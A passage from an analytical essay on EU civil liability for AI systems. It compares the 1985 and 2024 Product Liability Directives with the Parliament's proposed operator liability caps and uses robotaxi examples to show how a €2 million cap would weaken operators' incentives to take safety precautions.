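The 1985 Directive did not cap compensation. Article 16 allowed member states to limit a producer's total liability for death and personal injury caused by identical items with the same defect, provided the limit was at least €70 million. Germany set a limit of €85 million. France did not set one, so Galbois-Lehalle's statement is accurate for French victims but incomplete for the EU as a whole.

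The Parliament was therefore right that the figure concerned a whole series of products, but it mistakenly treated an optional limit as a general one. Countries that had not adopted a limit had no ceiling to compare with the draft's cap.

Where product liability was capped, the €70 million limit could cover every injury from a defect across an entire product line, whereas the draft's €2 million limit applied separately to each accident. Thirty-five accidents at the draft's maximum would therefore require as much total compensation as the lowest product liability limit. But the draft's cap could easily leave the victims of a single crash without full compensation, which the product liability limit would rarely do.

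### What changed in the 2024 Directive

Four years after the Parliament proposed caps for AI operators, the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, removed the option to cap liability for defective products. Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law may limit the liability that a manufacturer or other liable company owes to the injured person. Article 3 also prevents member states from reintroducing a cap in their own law.

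The 2024 Directive expressly treats software as a product. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who makes a product for their own use, so it covers a carmaker that runs its own robotaxis. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. Manufacturers can be liable for faulty updates, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety, as long as the updates remain within their control.

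Victims also receive help with proof. A court must presume that a product was defective if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume each one that the victim shows is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

Suppose a delivery robot suddenly swerves into a pedestrian and breaks her leg. She could argue that the swerve was an obvious malfunction and claim her full medical costs and lost earnings from the manufacturer, as well as compensation for pain if national law allows it. The manufacturer might still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

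Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. Germany's new law, which covers apps, software and AI systems, takes effect that day, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). If a country misses the deadline, victims there will generally be unable to rely on the Directive itself against a private company. In every member state, the 1985 Directive will continue to govern products that reached the market before 9 December 2026, so someone injured in 2028 by a robot sold in 2025 would still come under the old rules, including any national limit.

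The new Directive leaves gaps that operator liability could fill. If a robot injures someone but is as safe as the public is entitled to expect, it is not defective and the manufacturer owes nothing. The operator may still have caused the accident by cleaning the sensors badly or sending the robot into an unsuitable street. The Directive also excludes property used only for professional purposes, so a shop owner whose display is destroyed by a robot cannot claim compensation under it.

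The Directive also does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gave the example of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses.

Victims still depend on national law for claims against operators, and the 2024 Directive is clearer on this point than the Parliament's draft was. Article 2(4)(b) preserves national claims in contract and tort that rest on grounds other than a defect, which is the kind of express wording Wagner found missing in 2021. The French pedestrian keeps her claim against the robot's keeper, and the German pedestrian can still sue a careless operator for her whole loss.

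Protection against operators therefore still differs between countries, which the Parliament had wanted to avoid. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, again recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, this time with a single responsible operator. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High Risk AI Systems*, the study found that neither the 2024 Directive nor the withdrawn AI Liability Directive adequately addressed the risks of such systems.

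## Whether caps weaken operators' reasons to take care: the economic argument

A cap can also undermine liability's other aim, deterring harm, because an operator deciding how much to spend on safety has no financial stake in losses above the cap.

Wagner supplied the premise of this argument in his 2021 paper. An operator who must pay for all the harm a system causes will take every precaution worth its price, and will run the system only when its benefits exceed its total costs, including the cost of accidents. But Wagner objected to the caps because they would undercompensate victims, and did not argue that they would make operators less careful.

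### Care and activity levels

Economists distinguish between how carefully someone does a risky activity and how much of it they do. A taxi company takes care by cleaning its cars' sensors, and sets its activity level by deciding how many cars to send out and how often. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell developed the standard model of accident law around this distinction.

Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, used Shavell's model to assess the Parliament's proposal. In the model, both fault-based and strict liability can lead an operator to take the right amount of care, spending on precautions until another euro would prevent less than a euro of expected harm.

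Under fault-based liability, victims bear the losses from accidents that happen even though everyone was careful, so a careful operator can ignore those losses and may run the system too much. Under strict liability, the operator bears them and has a reason to run it less. Courts could hardly discourage excessive use by finding operators at fault for it, because outsiders rarely know how often and how intensively someone uses a system or how much they gain from it.

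Li and colleagues therefore favoured strict liability for frontend operators only where misuse could cause significant harm and the operator has substantial control. The Parliament intended its high-risk category for dangerous systems of this kind. Capping liability for them removes part of the extra incentive that justifies strict liability. This is an inference from the model, because Li and colleagues examined the draft's liability rules but did not discuss its caps.

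### The effect of a €2 million cap

Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, describe a strictly liable firm as minimising the sum of its spending on precautions and the damages it expects to pay. With a cap, the operator's yearly cost is:

cost of care + probability of harm × the smaller of the harm and the cap

Suppose a robotaxi company has a 2% chance each year of causing the crash in which four pedestrians lose €6 million between them. It could reduce that chance to 1% by spending €40,000 a year on a precaution. Expected harm would fall from €120,000 to €60,000 a year, saving society more than the precaution costs.

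If the pedestrians share a cap of €2 million, the precaution reduces the company's expected payments only from €40,000 to €20,000. The company would have to spend €40,000 to save €20,000, so it declines. Under a €10 million cap, like the one in Voss's draft, it would save the full €60,000 and take the precaution. In this example, any cap above €4 million would make the precaution worthwhile, including the €5 million cap that Germany applies to ordinary cars.

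If each pedestrian had a separate cap, the company would owe all €6 million and would take the precaution.

The cap also discourages precautions that make accidents less severe. Suppose driving more slowly would halve the pedestrians' losses to €3 million without changing the chance of a crash. Society would save €60,000 a year, but the company would save nothing because it would owe €2 million for a crash either way.

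Li and colleagues judge liability rules by who bears the risk as well as by the incentives they create. Welfare rises when losses fall on people who are less averse to risk or can spread the cost. A pedestrian who needs decades of care can't easily spread that cost, whereas a taxi company can buy insurance or raise its fares. Their model therefore counts against a low cap on this measure too.

### When a fault claim covers the rest

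The draft leaves unclear whether victims can still claim the rest of their loss under national fault-based rules. If they can, the result changes. A court could reasonably find a company careless for omitting a €40,000 precaution that would prevent €60,000 of expected harm. That company would then owe the full €6 million after a crash, while a careful one would owe only €2 million.

The company would take the precaution because being careful would cost it €60,000 a year (€40,000 for the precaution and €20,000 in expected damages), compared with €120,000 if it were careless.

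| Rule | Company's yearly cost without the precaution | Company's yearly cost with it | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no cap or €10 million cap | €120,000 | €100,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, €5 million cap | €100,000 | €90,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, €2 million cap, no fault claim | €40,000 | €60,000 | No |
| Strict liability, €2 million cap, uncapped fault claim | €120,000 | €60,000 | Yes |
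| Fault-based liability only | €120,000 | €40,000 | Yes |

These figures assume that victims can always prove carelessness, but the company may have reason to take the precaution even if they sometimes fail. With a €2 million cap, it will take the precaution if it expects victims to prove carelessness in more than one case in four.

That is probably realistic if the company sent out a taxi with broken sensors, but less certain if the dispute is about how closely staff should have supervised the software. Buiten and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as fault when people cannot reasonably anticipate what an AI system will do.

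Even if fault claims always succeeded, they would not correct the activity level. A careful company would pay €60,000 a year, but its taxis would cost society €100,000 in precautions and expected harm. If the service is worth €80,000 a year before these costs, running it earns the company €20,000 but leaves society €20,000 worse off.

Under fault-based liability alone, though, a careful company would pay only the €40,000 for the precaution and would have even less reason to limit its activity. Adding capped strict liability to an uncapped fault claim therefore improves on fault-based liability alone, but it gives companies less reason to limit their activity than uncapped strict liability would.

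Buiten and colleagues describe this combination as the usual arrangement. They do not assess the Parliament's caps, and their description would not fit the draft if the draft excluded fault claims.

### Smaller accidents and shared liability

Most accidents cost far less than €2 million, and the cap does not change an operator's reasons to prevent these accidents. The same precaution often prevents both small and large accidents. If the €40,000 precaution also cut the yearly chance of a €100,000 accident from 50% to 25%, it would save the company another €25,000. The total saving under the €2 million cap would then be €45,000, so the precaution would be worth taking.

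The cap therefore matters most for precautions against rare disasters, such as a backup system that stops a whole fleet safely after a cyberattack. These precautions are especially relevant to the draft because the Parliament made the severity of possible harm part of its test for high risk.

Removing the cap would not always produce the right amount of care. Buiten and colleagues consider accidents that two parties can prevent only if both take care. A self-driving car, for example, needs both reliable sensors and working software. If a court cannot tell who was careless and makes each party pay half, each will spend too little on safety, even when victims receive full compensation.

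In the taxi example, a company that expected to pay half of the €6 million would decline the €40,000 precaution because it would save the company only €30,000. With a €2 million cap, the saving would fall to €10,000. The draft would divide the cost between operators according to their control over the risk, not equally, but a company with half the control would face the same calculation. Buiten and colleagues suggest that efficient care in such cases may require punitive damages, so that the parties together pay more than the victim lost. A cap would instead have them pay less than the victim lost whenever the loss exceeded the cap.

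### Firms with few assets and their insurers

A cap makes no difference to a firm that would go bankrupt before reaching it, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a start-up has €500,000 in assets and no insurance. Cutting the yearly risk of the crash from 2% to 1% would reduce its expected payments by only €5,000, with or without a €2 million cap.

Both teams recognised the problem of insolvency but were cautious about compulsory insurance. Li and colleagues considered it "open to debate" whether the law should require insurance for relatively new risks such as harm from AI. Buiten and colleagues thought compulsory insurance could at least partly protect start-ups and their victims but would weaken the insured firm's incentive to reduce harm.

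How much insurance weakens that incentive depends on how the premium is set. If the start-up pays the same premium with or without the precaution, it has no financial reason to spend €40,000 on safety. If the insurer can check for the precaution and adjust the price, it could offer a discount of up to €20,000 on a €2 million policy. That is four times what the start-up would save without insurance, but less than the precaution costs. On a policy covering the whole €6 million, the discount could reach €60,000.

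The draft's insurance duty could make a poor firm more careful than unlimited liability without insurance would. But this doesn't justify the cap, since lawmakers can require insurance without limiting liability, as Wagner proposed. The cap most affects wealthy companies, which would otherwise have to pay for losses above €2 million from their own assets.

Insurers may also find it hard to adjust premiums to an operator's behaviour while they have few past claims to learn from. They could make cover conditional on visible precautions, such as installing updates, but that would do little to reduce risks that insurers do not yet understand.

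### Operators with little control

Li and colleagues doubted that heavy liability for frontend operators would prevent many accidents involving highly autonomous systems, because these systems leave operators few decisions. If an operator can do little to improve safety, capping its liability cannot make it much less careful.

They did not conclude that operators with limited control should escape liability, because operators remain responsible for maintenance and updates. Buiten and colleagues add that operators decide whether and how to use the system. When operators have limited control, how much they use the system matters more than how much care they take. A cap can still do harm because it reduces their financial reason to use the system less.

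This defence is weaker for backend operators. Li and colleagues argued that they should be strictly liable however dangerous the application, because a failure in their services can disable the whole system. They also criticised the Parliament for comparing how much control frontend and backend operators have, since each can prevent accidents that the other cannot. For example, a navigation provider is best placed to prevent errors in its own service, however much control the taxi company using it has. Where the draft covered backend operators of high-risk systems, its cap would also have limited the liability of companies with considerable influence over safety.

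### Insurability and useful innovation

Zech defended liability caps as a way to make strict liability insurable. An operator that cannot get insurance at a reasonable price may decide not to run a useful system. A coverage limit in the insurance policy would protect the insurer, but a cautious firm may be unwilling to bear liability above that limit.

Buiten and colleagues argue more generally that strict liability could lead operators to use AI less than would be best for society, because an operator pays for the harm its system causes but may not profit from all the good it does. For example, a driverless taxi that replaces a less safe human driver benefits pedestrians, who pay the company nothing for the accidents the taxi avoids. Buiten and colleagues also share the Parliament's concern that liability could keep start-ups from raising money.

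They also recognised that liability can have the opposite effect by encouraging firms to develop safer technology, which may make customers more willing to use it. Without liability, potential users may delay adopting firms' products because they correctly expect the firms to neglect safety.

If useful systems do need financial help, a cap distributes it badly. In the taxi example, the €2 million cap saves a careless company €80,000 a year in expected damages, but a careful company only €40,000. An operator whose system never causes losses above the cap gets no help, however useful the system is. A public grant would not have to favour dangerous systems. Buiten and colleagues note that choosing strict over fault-based liability strengthens the case for public support for innovation.

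They also quote Wagner's earlier essay *Robot Liability* (2019), which describes protecting firms from responsibility for harm as "a subsidization of dangerous activities". Wagner expected such protection to lead to too much of those activities. This is close to the incentive argument against caps, but he was writing about protection from liability in general, a year before the Parliament proposed its draft.

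The argument that caps protect innovation is more persuasive if the technology that AI would replace also benefits from a cap. In Germany, keepers of conventional cars are strictly liable only up to €5 million, so unlimited strict liability could put driverless taxis at a disadvantage. An equal cap would avoid that disadvantage, but a cap of €2 million would favour driverless taxis whether or not they were safer.

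### Doubts about whether liability improves safety

In a 2025 study for the European Parliament, Andrea Bertolini recommended a strict liability rule and opposed any limit on the amount or type of compensation under it. Bertolini argued that a single cap could not suit very different systems. A maximum of €2 million might be too high for a smart-home device but "absolutely inadequate" for a driverless car accident involving several parties, or for a faulty medical device.

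A cap that is too high for a smart-home device does little harm because it does not increase what the operator owes, though the draft's insurance duty might require the operator to buy more cover than necessary. The objection that the cap is too low for some other systems is more serious. It supports sector-specific rules, which Li and colleagues and Buiten and colleagues both prefer.

Bertolini opposed caps, but his study does not rely on the argument that they make operators careless. It found no evidence that product liability had led firms to invest more in safety, and attributed such investment more to safety regulation and concern for reputation. If the same is true of operators, a cap would leave victims with less compensation but cause few additional accidents.

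Experience with product liability may be a poor guide, though. Bertolini also reported that few cases under the 1985 Product Liability Directive reached court and that even fewer claimants won. Producers who seldom have to pay may have little reason to change their behaviour. Operators could respond more strongly to a strict liability rule under which victims regularly succeed. Buiten and colleagues cite research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo on medical implants to support the view that liability can encourage firms to develop technology that reduces risk. Neither piece of evidence concerns caps, so neither can show how much less careful operators would be under a €2 million limit.

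Even if liability had little effect on care, it could still affect how much people use AI systems, through prices. Bertolini expected operators to insure themselves and pass the premiums on to customers, especially those with few alternatives. If the premium reflects only the first €2 million of harm from a crash, the fare for a driverless taxi will not include the rest of the expected harm, and people will take more rides than if the fare included all of it.
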